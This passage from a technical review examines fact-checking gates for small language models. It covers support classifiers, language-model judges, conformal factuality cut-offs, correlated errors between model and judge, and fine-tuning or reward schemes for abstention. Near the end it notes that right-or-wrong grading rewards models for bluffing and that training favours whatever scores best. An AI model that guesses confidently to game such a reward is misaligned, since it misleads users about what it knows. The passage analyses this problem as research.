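| Nimble v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Nimble v4 max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | Three commercial models | 79.5 |

The best checkers are only about two points ahead of MiniCheck-7B. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets in the collection, the leading systems all score around 60%, which isn't much better than guessing.

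GauntletScore's result comes from the developers who sell it, and outsiders can't rerun the system. The 95% interval for its score runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is level with Nimble v4 max. Its clearest advantage is on long news articles with multi-sentence summaries that contain one wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, used alone on the whole summary, caught 21. In several cases, GauntletScore did better because it read the summary one sentence at a time, a method any designer could copy.

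Hobbs and Hinson also added a rule that compares the numbers in a statement with those in its source. It decided 136 cases, stopping 29 unsupported statements and 107 supported ones. The test had about three and a half times as many supported statements as unsupported ones, so the rule stopped roughly 0.45% of each group and was little better than chance. Exact matching works in Solatorio's protocol because a tag links each number to one record, whereas in ordinary prose a program has to work out which numbers belong together.

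Scores on one benchmark don't transfer reliably to another. *InFi-Check* (2026) tested MiniCheck-7B on its own collection of finer-grained errors and measured a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with about 93.5% for checkers trained for that task. The trained checkers probably benefited from similar training examples, but MiniCheck-7B also scored only 70.8% on another dataset, FRANK. Llama 3.1 8B, without special training, caught only 18% of the errors in the new collection, so a small chat model makes a poor gate unless it is trained for the task.

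### Judges that are language models

A language-model judge with search can check a claim without being given a source document. It turns the claim into search queries, reads the results and gives a verdict. This lets it check claims that no database covers, but the verdict depends on what the search returns and which pages the judge relies on. If it finds the same mistaken page that was the source of the answering model's error, it will probably confirm the error.

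GauntletScore normally searches the web and weighs the sources it finds. Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for LLM-AggreFact, which supplies the evidence, so their 79.5% measures only how well the system checks claims against that evidence and doesn't cover its search.

Judges can also be inconsistent. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared a judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an ordinary program on 112 argument graphs, which are diagrams of how statements support or attack each other. The researchers added a defect, such as a missing field or a circular argument, to copies of the graphs, and both methods caught nearly all of the defects. But the judge also reported defects in 9.8% of the correct graphs, and its verdict changed on 6.2% of them when it checked the same graph three times. The program made neither kind of error and took about a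 millisecond, compared with 2.8 seconds for the judge.

A program should therefore do any check that has an exact rule, but someone has to write the rule first. When Bąba and Chudziak had a model fill in extra details for the graphs, it invented values for a field whose permitted values they had never listed. This affected 24 of the 112 graphs, and neither method could have caught it.

A designer who combines several judges can trade missed errors against false alarms by changing how many votes it takes to reject an answer. Kadaboina had three Claude models review 100 faulty programs and 100 that were supposed to be correct. When two votes were enough to reject a program, the models caught 98% of the faulty programs and flagged 27% of the others. When all three had to agree, they caught 88% and flagged 10%. Some of the supposedly correct programs they flagged did contain bugs that the test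 suite had missed, so the true false-alarm rates are lower.

When small judges err, they may tend to accept wrong answers, which is the more dangerous error for a gate. In *SLMJury* (2026), such mistakes made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best judges, one of which had 8 billion parameters.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 does not guarantee a limit on how many errors will pass. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the cut-off so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to written answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

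1. Collect $n$ questions and the model's answers, split the answers into claims, and label each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference.
2. Give each claim a score, using any method.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every unsupported claim.
4. Sort these $n$ cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will accept.
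5. For each new answer, delete the claims that don't score above this cut-off.

With 50 questions and an accepted error rate of 10%, the position is 46, counting from the lowest cut-off. The cut-off needed for a new question is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places below, between or above the other 50. The 46th cut-off therefore has at least a 46/51 chance, or 90.2%, of being high enough.

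The argument requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, but if they are useless, the system deletes nearly everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. It raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 78% to 93% for Natural Questions, while keeping most of the claims.

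The guarantee is an average over questions. If four in five questions were easy, a system could meet a 90% target by being right on 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones. An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported claims. If half the answers were empty, a fifth of the rest could contain errors and the system would still meet the target.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method with retrieved text and models from 135 million parameters upwards. They found that at high factuality targets, the filter often removed most or all of the answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that sampling answers whose claims already score well, instead of deleting claims afterwards, gives more useful answers at the same target.

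Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Factuality also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration examples brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

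This problem especially affects small models because developers often compress them. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the precision of the weights, or the randomness of the output, could undermine the guarantee even when the questions stayed the same. A developer who calibrates a 16-bit model and then ships a 4-bit version would need to recalibrate.

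A small calibration set also makes the cut-off fragile. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 30 calibration questions in some tests, including ones with Llama 3.1 8B. At a 95% target, the formula gives position 30 of 30, so the most demanding question alone determines how much the system deletes from every answer.

The scorer can be small, which is encouraging for small systems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a classifier with 184 million parameters did about as well as much larger language models. They report a reduction in computation of more than 100-fold, but their own estimates give about 29-fold for a single pass by the model they compare it with. The larger figure may include the repeated scoring they used for language models.

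These gates test whether evidence supports an answer, and a supported answer can still be false. Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct answer as one that follows from a reference, which could be a set of Wikipedia pages, and the correctness labels can come from an automatic checker. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to supply the labels in their experiments, after comparing its labels with human ones. They also assumed that retrieval always found enough evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a gate's guarantee has no basis when retrieval fails.

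### How much a gate improves a model

A gate's value depends on the model as well as the gate. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are true, $t$ the share of true answers that pass and $f$ the share of false answers that pass. Then

$$\text{coverage} = pt + (1-p)f \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

where accuracy is the share of passed answers that are true. The table uses invented figures for two models and two gates.

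| Model right | Gate passes | Accuracy of passed answers (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% of true, 10% of false | 95.7 | 69.5 |
| 70% | 90% of true, 30% of false | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 40% | 95% of true, 10% of false | 86.4 | 44.0 |
| 40% | 90% of true, 30% of false | 66.7 | 54.0 |

For every 100 questions, the good model and good gate give the reader 66.5 true answers and 3 false ones. The poor model and poor gate give 36 true answers and 18 false ones, so a third of the answers the reader sees are wrong.

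The formula is simpler in odds. Passing a gate multiplies the odds that an answer is true by $t/f$. The good gate multiplies them by 9.5, which turns 7 to 3 into about 22 to 1, and the poor gate by 3, which turns 2 to 3 into 2 to 1. A weak model therefore needs a much better gate than a strong one to reach the same accuracy.

Measured rates are closer to those of the poor gate. Hobbs and Hinson report pass rates for GauntletScore and for a component they call Reader A. The table applies these rates to a model with 31.9% of its claims supported, the share Zhao and colleagues found for their largest LMLM. In the last row, a claim passes only if two of the component models both found it supported with high confidence.

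| Gate | Supported claims passed (%) | Unsupported claims passed (%) | Passed claims that are supported (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Reader A alone | 89.1 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 51.2 |
| GauntletScore | 81.9 | 22.8 | 62.7 | 41.7 |
| Two confident readers | 25.6 | 1.1 | 91.3 | 8.9 |

This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark's statements came mostly from larger models, and the last row pools all the statements while the two rows above it average over the datasets. Still, it suggests that the best available classifiers can't make a weak model reliable without discarding most of what it writes. Improving the model's use of retrieved text would probably help more than raising a classifier's balanced accuracy by another point or two.

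The table also measures only support. For false claims that the source itself contains, even a perfect support gate has an $f$ of 100%.

### When the model and the gate make the same mistakes

The arithmetic holds only if $f$ is right for the errors this model makes. If the gate is another language model, it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text.

Suppose the good gate checks 100 answers from the model that is right 70% of the time, and 10 of the 30 wrong answers repeat a common mistake that the gate's model also makes, so the gate passes nine of them. It also passes two of the other 20 wrong answers. The reader sees 11 false answers instead of 3, and accuracy falls from 95.7% to 85.8%. Coverage rises from 69.5% to 77.5%, so a developer who watched only coverage would think the system had improved.

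*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake. The proposal also usually has a larger model check a smaller one. The paper recommends measuring error rates for each pair of model and judge against known answers.

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. A second good gate with independent errors would cut the share of false answers that pass from 10% to 1% and raise accuracy from 95.7% to 99.5%, while one that always agreed with the first would change neither figure. In Kadaboina's pilot, three copies of the same Claude model, with randomness turned off, always gave identical verdicts, so the second and third added no information.

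Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and decision models, which output probabilities for fixed choices instead of writing text.

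*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models often failed on different cases when used as judges. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in one kind of task and 20.6% in another. Without the error rates, these figures don't show that the errors were independent, because the errors of independent judges also overlap. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all the errors that either judge makes, two independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%.

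A gate that accepts many wrong answers from any model can also look like one that shares a particular model's mistakes. To distinguish the two, *Verification Mirage* (2026) has each model check wrong answers from itself and from other models, with the source hidden. It then tests whether each model accepts its own errors more often, after adjusting for how lenient the model is and how convincing each model's errors are. Developers could run the same comparison on a small model and its gate before relying on them together.

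Exact matching against a database avoids the judge's factual errors, but only if the database comes from a different source than the model's. A gate that used the LMLM's own database would pass any fact the annotator got wrong, because the model's lookup and the gate's check would return the same value.

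## What a model learns from answers that passed a gate

Premise 5 is that training a model on statements that passed a gate leaves good judgement in its weights. Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct test of this, because the model learns to reproduce the answers that passed.

### Filtering, then fine-tuning

The usual method is rejection fine-tuning. A developer has a model write several answers to each question, discards the ones the gate rejects, and fine-tunes a model on the rest. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, added up over the surviving answers only:

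$$L = -\sum_{i\,:\,G(x_i,\,y_i)=1} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question with any retrieved passages, $y_i$ is an answer, and $G$ is 1 if the gate passes it.

The method is common in programming, where running the code gives a fairly thorough check. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter model attempted each task in a collection ten times, and the researchers kept the 6,548 attempts whose code passed the tests. One round of fine-tuning on these attempts raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from about 11% to about 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model's main fault was badly formatted commands. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning the correct format, which was easy to learn because every successful attempt had to use it.

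Judgement is harder to learn this way. Suppose a model tries four times to answer how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024, and the gate compares the final number from each attempt with 5.7%.

| Attempt | Answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| The model looks up the full-year figure and copies it | 5.7% | Passes |
| The model writes the figure from memory | 5.7% | Passes |
| The model retrieves the old press release and the revision, and copies whichever comes last | 5.7% | Passes |
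| The lookup fails, and the model replies that it can't confirm the figure | None | Rejects |

A model can learn how to write a lookup from answers that passed the gate, because the lookup request is part of the text it learns to reproduce. It learns much less about when to look something up, because answers from memory passed too. A developer could keep only the attempts that contain a lookup, but the model would then learn to look everything up rather than judge when a lookup is needed.

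Answers that passed the gate could teach a model something about weighing sources. Copying the last passage worked here by luck and would fail about half the time if the order of the passages varied. Over many examples, the dates on the passages would predict the right answer better than their order, so a model might learn to prefer revisions. But the gate needs a correct answer for every conflict, which contested questions don't have.

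Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is even harder to learn from answers that passed the gate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. Leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. They still often answered correctly after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without any passages, so memory alone doesn't explain these correct answers.

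On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with passages that didn't contain enough information to answer them. Suppose a model answered 35% of those questions correctly and all of the others. A gate that checked only answers would pass 64 out of 100, and about 19 of those 64, or 30%, would lack sufficient evidence, so training on them would teach the model to answer without it.

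A gate that checks whether the passages support the answer would remove those 19, but the training set would then contain no examples of how to respond when the passages are insufficient.

If the gate passes only correct answers, the training data has no examples of declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training that always supplies an answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning, but they also fine-tuned two models on reference answers. In a separate run, they had each model write 256 answers to every training question, then fine-tuned it on its own correct reasoning and on examples ending in "I don't know" for the questions it never got right. The table shows averages over four question sets, with retrieved passages.

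| Model and training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Trained on reference answers | 40.9 | 59.1 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers and "I don't know" | 41.1 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Trained on reference answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers and "I don't know" | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |

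Training on reference answers made both models slightly more accurate, but they stopped declining to answer altogether. Qwen gave wrong answers to most of the questions it had previously declined. Adding "I don't know" examples helped Qwen a great deal but Llama hardly at all, so it isn't a dependable fix.

Reasoning models show a related weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that called for abstention, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. This may be partly because such training mostly uses problems that have an answer.

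### Why the loss can't separate abstaining from guessing

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. They consider a model that should answer only when the retrieved passages support the answer, even if it could recall the answer from its weights. For each question $q$ with reference answer $g$, they build three contexts from supporting documents $S$ and related documents $D$ that don't support the answer.

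| Context | Documents | Growth example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C^+$ | $S$ | The revised figure for 2024 | 5.7% |
| $C^\pm$ | $S$ and $D$ | The revised figure and an article about another year | 5.7% |
| $C^0$ | $D$ | Only the article about another year | "Insufficient information." |

The question and the unhelpful documents stay the same, so the model can't get the targets right by learning that certain questions are unanswerable. The middle context is meant to stop it from declining whenever an unhelpful document appears.

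Let $\ell(a; q, C)$ be the negative log probability of the whole target $a$ given the question and the context, and let $a_0$ be the abstention. The loss for one triplet of contexts is

$$L = \ell(g; q, C^+) + \alpha\,\ell(g; q, C^\pm) + \gamma\,\ell(a_0; q, C^0)$$

The main experiment uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives training on answers only.

Proposition 1 assumes a finite set of triplets in which no input has two different targets, and a model that can assign any probabilities to the outputs for each input. If $\gamma$ is 0, no term in the loss involves $C^0$, so minimising the loss leaves the model's behaviour there undetermined. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both positive, the minimum puts all the probability on the reference answer for $C^+$ and $C^\pm$, and on the abstention for $C^0$.

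Two imaginary models illustrate this. Both read equally well when they have the evidence, but one abstains without it and the other guesses.

| | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer given $C^+$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the right answer given $C^\pm$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Probability of abstaining given $C^0$ | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Loss on answers only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
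| Full loss | 0.29 | 2.57 |

The first loss gives a training program no reason to prefer either model. The second separates them clearly.

A second proposition uses the loss to bound the model's errors. The model makes an error when it gives the reference answer at least as much probability as the abstention when support is missing, or the reverse when support is present. If the three possible errors are weighted by 1, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, their total is at most $L / \log 2$. The smallest weight in the experiment is 0.5, so a triplet with a loss below about 0.35 can't contain an error. The abstaining model's loss of 0.29 is below this threshold.

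Proposition 1 doesn't predict that a model trained only on answers will guess. A real network uses the same weights for every input, so training on $C^+$ also changes its behaviour on $C^0$. The loss doesn't determine the direction of that change, so it has to be found by experiment.

### Training with matched abstentions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with low-rank adapters on 2,147 triplets. They tested it on 863 other questions from four datasets, both with and without supporting documents. Questions in three of the datasets need several facts, while those in the fourth, TriviaQA, are mostly simple. The table gives averages over the datasets.

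| Training | Right with support (%) | Answered without support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 100 |
| None, but the prompt asks for abstention | 30.06 | 33.15 |
| Answers only | 66.13 | 100 |
| Answers and matched abstentions | 66.13 | 0 |
| Answers, and abstentions paired with unrelated documents | 65.62 | 66.58 |
| Abstentions only | 0 | 0 |

A model trained only on answers never declined to answer, as if every search had succeeded. Adding the matched abstentions to its training data removed all the unsupported answers with little or no loss of accuracy. Median accuracy over three runs was 66.13% both with and without the abstentions. A question-by-question comparison puts the change at −0.58 points, with a 95% interval from −1.84 to 0.67. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave nearly the same results.

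The untrained model's scores are less informative. Fixed wording rules determined what counted as an abstention, and accuracy required an exact match, so a wordy reply could count as neither an abstention nor a correct answer.

Abstentions paired with another question's documents worked much less well, although the model saw just as many. It may have learned to decline when the documents were unrelated to the question, which is easier than noticing that relevant documents lack the answer. On TriviaQA, this model still answered 99.22% of questions without support, and asking for abstention in the prompt did no better (99.61%). It is probably hardest to stop a model from using its memory on simple trivia questions, because it is more likely to remember the answers.

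The learned boundary carried over when Li and colleagues replaced keyword search with a method that compares vectors, and the model answered only 0.10% of the unsupported questions. But it didn't carry over to incomplete evidence. When the documents included one supporting passage but lacked the other facts needed, the model answered 83.07% of the time. For the question about the team that Joe Buck's father broadcast for, such a passage might name the father but not the team. In three other tests, with specially written passages that didn't support an answer, the model answered 76.50% to 99.30% of the time.

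Li and colleagues infer from the change of search method that the model responds to missing support rather than to surface features of keyword search. The partial-evidence result suggests the model may have learned something narrower, which is to check whether any passage closely matches the question. That check would work when either search method finds nothing relevant, but it would fail when one good passage is present and other evidence is missing. This failure is a serious limit for a small model, because searches often succeed only partly on questions that need several facts. Training on partial contexts with abstention targets is the obvious next experiment.

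The method also works better when evidence is missing than when it is misleading. Suppose the only document in $C^0$ were the old press release giving 5.6%. The target would still be "Insufficient information", even though the document gives a clear answer and no sign that the figure was revised. A model could learn that target only by using outside knowledge or by memorising which documents to distrust.

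The experiment used reference answers rather than model-written answers that had passed a gate. The argument about the loss applies to both, since a gate that passes only correct answers also lets through no abstentions. A developer could use a support classifier to build the missing examples: take a question whose answer passed, remove every passage the classifier labels as supporting that answer, and make abstention the new target. However, even the best support classifiers still make many mistakes, which would enter the training data.

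### The cost of more abstention

Other attempts to train abstention have lost more correct answers. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model using information about whether the passages were sufficient. They could make it abstain more, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that an earlier project, Trust-Align, had trained to decline when the documents don't state the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every model outside the pair attempted at least 78.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

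The questions it skipped weren't especially hard. Other models got 65.7% of them right, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. Scoring explains part of the mismatch, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which the Trust-Align models were trained not to use. A model trained with matched abstentions would probably lose marks there for the same reason. Declining a question that the model could answer from memory makes sense in a tool that must cite a source for everything, but much less sense in a general assistant.

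Developers can also choose which training questions get an abstention without knowing which answers are correct. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) ranks training questions by the average log probability the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. The lowest-ranked questions get "I'm not sure" as their target, and the rest keep the model's answer. The paper reports that this performs about as well as using correctness labels. However, the ranking measures only the model's confidence, so a misconception that the model repeats confidently would stay in the training set as an answer.

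### How a true answer can teach a model to make things up

The gate checks the answer and its source, but the effect of training also depends on what the model already knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?", with the reference answer "Hubbard County". Before training, the paper's model gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico.

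Training on the right answer can lower the loss in two ways. The model can memorise this one fact, which helps with a single question, or it can become more likely to write a specific place name when it has nothing to recall, which affects every question of this kind. Someone who knows where Benedict is could give the same answer with good reason. The model had no such fact to recall, so even a correct answer is an example of answering confidently without knowledge.

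*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this account. It found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer instead.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the damage using PaLM 2-S, a Google model, without any retrieved text. They asked each question with ten different prompts, sampling many answers, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. But as it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell:

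$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set, and accuracy is in per cent. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. A model trained for a long time only on facts that were true but unknown to it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions on its best-known facts, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

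Stopping training early avoided most of this because the model hadn't yet learned many of the unknown facts. Relabelling the unknown facts as "I don't know" also helped. With half the training facts unknown, the model trained on true answers got 43 out of 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. With the new labels, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined the other 41. That is better where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, despite the loss of some correct answers.

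### Asserting and forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They question the explanation that the model learns a habit of asserting. In their main test, the model's accuracy on facts it had known well fell about 15 points from its peak as the model learned new facts.

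To find the cause, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They argue that if the harm came from a habit of answering unfamiliar questions, both kinds of name should cause it. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Names that mixed the two styles fell in between, with larger drops for names whose internal representations in the model were more similar to those of real cities.

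They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to answer that Milan is in Greece.

This is strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against a habit of making things up. The test covered facts the model had known, and such a habit would show mainly on facts it had never known. The model could also have learned to answer confidently about random identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names. Forgetting and the habit could both be real, and both are reasons not to train a small model to recite answers it doesn't know.

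Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. One penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of a copy frozen after a short round of training on known facts. The model still learned almost as many new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell by 2 points instead of about 15. The other remedy updates only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freezes the feed-forward layers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and got 93.1% of the old ones right, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

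The second remedy especially suits a system with an external store, since the developer wants the model to learn a procedure and leave the facts in the store. But these experiments used questions without passages, so they don't show how well a model trained this way would learn to use a lookup tool.

The danger is greatest when a developer uses retrieval to produce the answers and then trains the model on them without the retrieved passages. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and others in which a model trained on text generated with retrieval was less factually accurate than one trained on text generated without it. The text generated with retrieval presumably contained facts that the model being trained hadn't already learned. Keeping the passage in the training input is better because the model can then lower the loss by copying from it, but this works only if the passage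 supports the answer.

### Correct text against the model's own text

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning it on text it had written itself. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to write longer answers: biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

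The researchers split each text into single claims and filtered them with either an external or an internal filter. The external filter, MiniCheck, was the usual kind of support gate and compared each claim with a Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicted from the model's activations whether a claim was true. The researchers treated the probe's predictions as what the model "believes". They merged the claims that passed into a new text, or replaced the original text with a refusal if none passed. They gave every version of a text the same number of claims so that length wouldn't distort the comparison.

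The table shows Mistral 7B's results for biographies of people who weren't in the training set. MiniCheck also did the scoring.

| Training text | Filter | Claims supported (%) | Claims per biography | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| The model's own | Random choice | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
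| The model's own | MiniCheck | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| The model's own | Probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

Training on text that the model had written and the gate had passed gave results 14.6 points better than training on Wikipedia. In two cases, training on Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims, from 47.4% to 25.8% in Llama 2's plot summaries and from 28.7% to 21.4% in Gemma's. Newman and colleagues suggest the same cause as Gekhman's team, that correct but unfamiliar claims encourage a model to make claims about things it doesn't know.

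Filtering with the probe gave better results than filtering with MiniCheck in nearly every comparison, although the probe let more false claims into the training text. MiniCheck was also the judge, which should have favoured the models trained on text it had filtered, so the result is more convincing than if the probe had been the judge. The claims that only the probe accepted were usually less detailed than those that only MiniCheck accepted, so some of the gain may come from writing vaguer statements that are easier to get right.

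Much of the improvement had nothing to do with checking facts. The random filter alone raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 53.4%, presumably by teaching the model to write less and refuse more often. MiniCheck added 16.1 points, and the probe another 7.1. Writing less also meant making fewer supported claims. The untrained model's biographies contained about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones, while the best model's contained about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported when it didn't refuse.

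These results are a reason to be selective about which gate-passed answers to use when training a system with an external store. A gate can confirm that a claim is supported, but a useful training example should also contain only information the model could have drawn from its weights or from the passages in its input. The probe is one way to test whether the information is in the weights. It still depends on some outside checking, since the researchers trained it on MiniCheck's verdicts for a separate set of subjects. It also can't add knowledge. Newman and colleagues note that if a model has no information about a subject, their method could at best train it to refuse.

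### Learning from failed attempts

Rejection fine-tuning discards a whole attempt when its final answer fails, even if most of the steps were good. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, try to keep the good steps. All their experiments are in programming, where an attempt consists of many actions, such as opening a file or editing a line.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on attempts by a stronger system, 5,000 that had solved the task and 5,000 that hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step of the failed attempts, for $660 in total. The training program left harmful steps out of the loss but kept them in the input, as an LMLM's training does with looked-up values. The model therefore learns from what followed a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

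| Training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| All attempts, with no steps left out | 28.5 |
| Successful attempts only | 30.9 |
| All attempts, without the harmful steps in failed ones | 32.2 |

The gain over ordinary rejection fine-tuning is small, at 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). With either method, the model solved 45.8% of tasks at least once in seven tries. The failed attempts seem to have made the model more consistent without extending the range of problems it could solve.

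The labels were also poor. Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps among 444 that people had checked. Also leaving out the steps labeled harmful in successful attempts lowered the score to 29.4%, perhaps because many of those labels were wrong. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used a simpler rule that worked at least as well. It searched for error messages from the computer and left out the actions that had caused them, which improved performance by more than 2 points.

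A lookup system could use the same idea, although these papers don't test it. If a model requests growth for the fourth quarter and then corrects the request to the full year, the developer could leave the first request out of the loss and keep the correction. If the model makes the right request but miscopies the result, the request is still worth training on. An empty result or a rejected request would be as easy to detect as a compiler error.

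Labelling steps would also let a developer keep the fourth attempt at the growth question, in which the model wrote that it couldn't confirm the figure. Somebody would first have to label that step as good, because a gate that only checks whether answers are correct can't do so. If none of the sampled attempts abstained, the developer would have to write an abstention, as in the matched contexts, or reward one when it occurs.

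## Rewards for truth and for declining to answer

Rejection fine-tuning throws away the answers that a gate rejects. Reinforcement learning uses them too, by giving them a low reward that makes them less likely. A developer can also reward an abstention differently from a wrong answer. Choosing the rewards is the hard part, because training favours whatever scores best, even if the developer didn't intend it.

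### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading therefore encourages models to bluff. Their proof also covers uncertainty about which answer key applies, because some answer always has a better expected score than abstaining.

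If a wrong answer costs $c$, the expected score for answering is $p - (1-p)c$. Answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer costs 1, 75% when it costs 3 and 90% when it costs 9.

The penalty also makes lookups more valuable. Suppose the model would get a growth rate right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a lookup. With no penalty, the lookup raises the expected score from 0.6 to 0.95. With a penalty of 3, answering from memory has an expected score of −0.6, so without a lookup the model does best to decline and score 0. The lookup raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8.

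A penalty sets the threshold but doesn't give the model an estimate of $p$. A model that can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones will answer everything or nothing, depending on $c$.

### Rewarding responses that no retrieved page contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The model answers from its weights, and during training a gate scores the response against retrieved documents.

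1. **Collect pages.** The researchers took real chatbot requests that called for checkable facts. For each one, they searched Google using an existing response and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped requests with fewer than three.
2. **Generate.** The model writes several responses to a request without seeing the pages.
3. **Retrieve.** For each response, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
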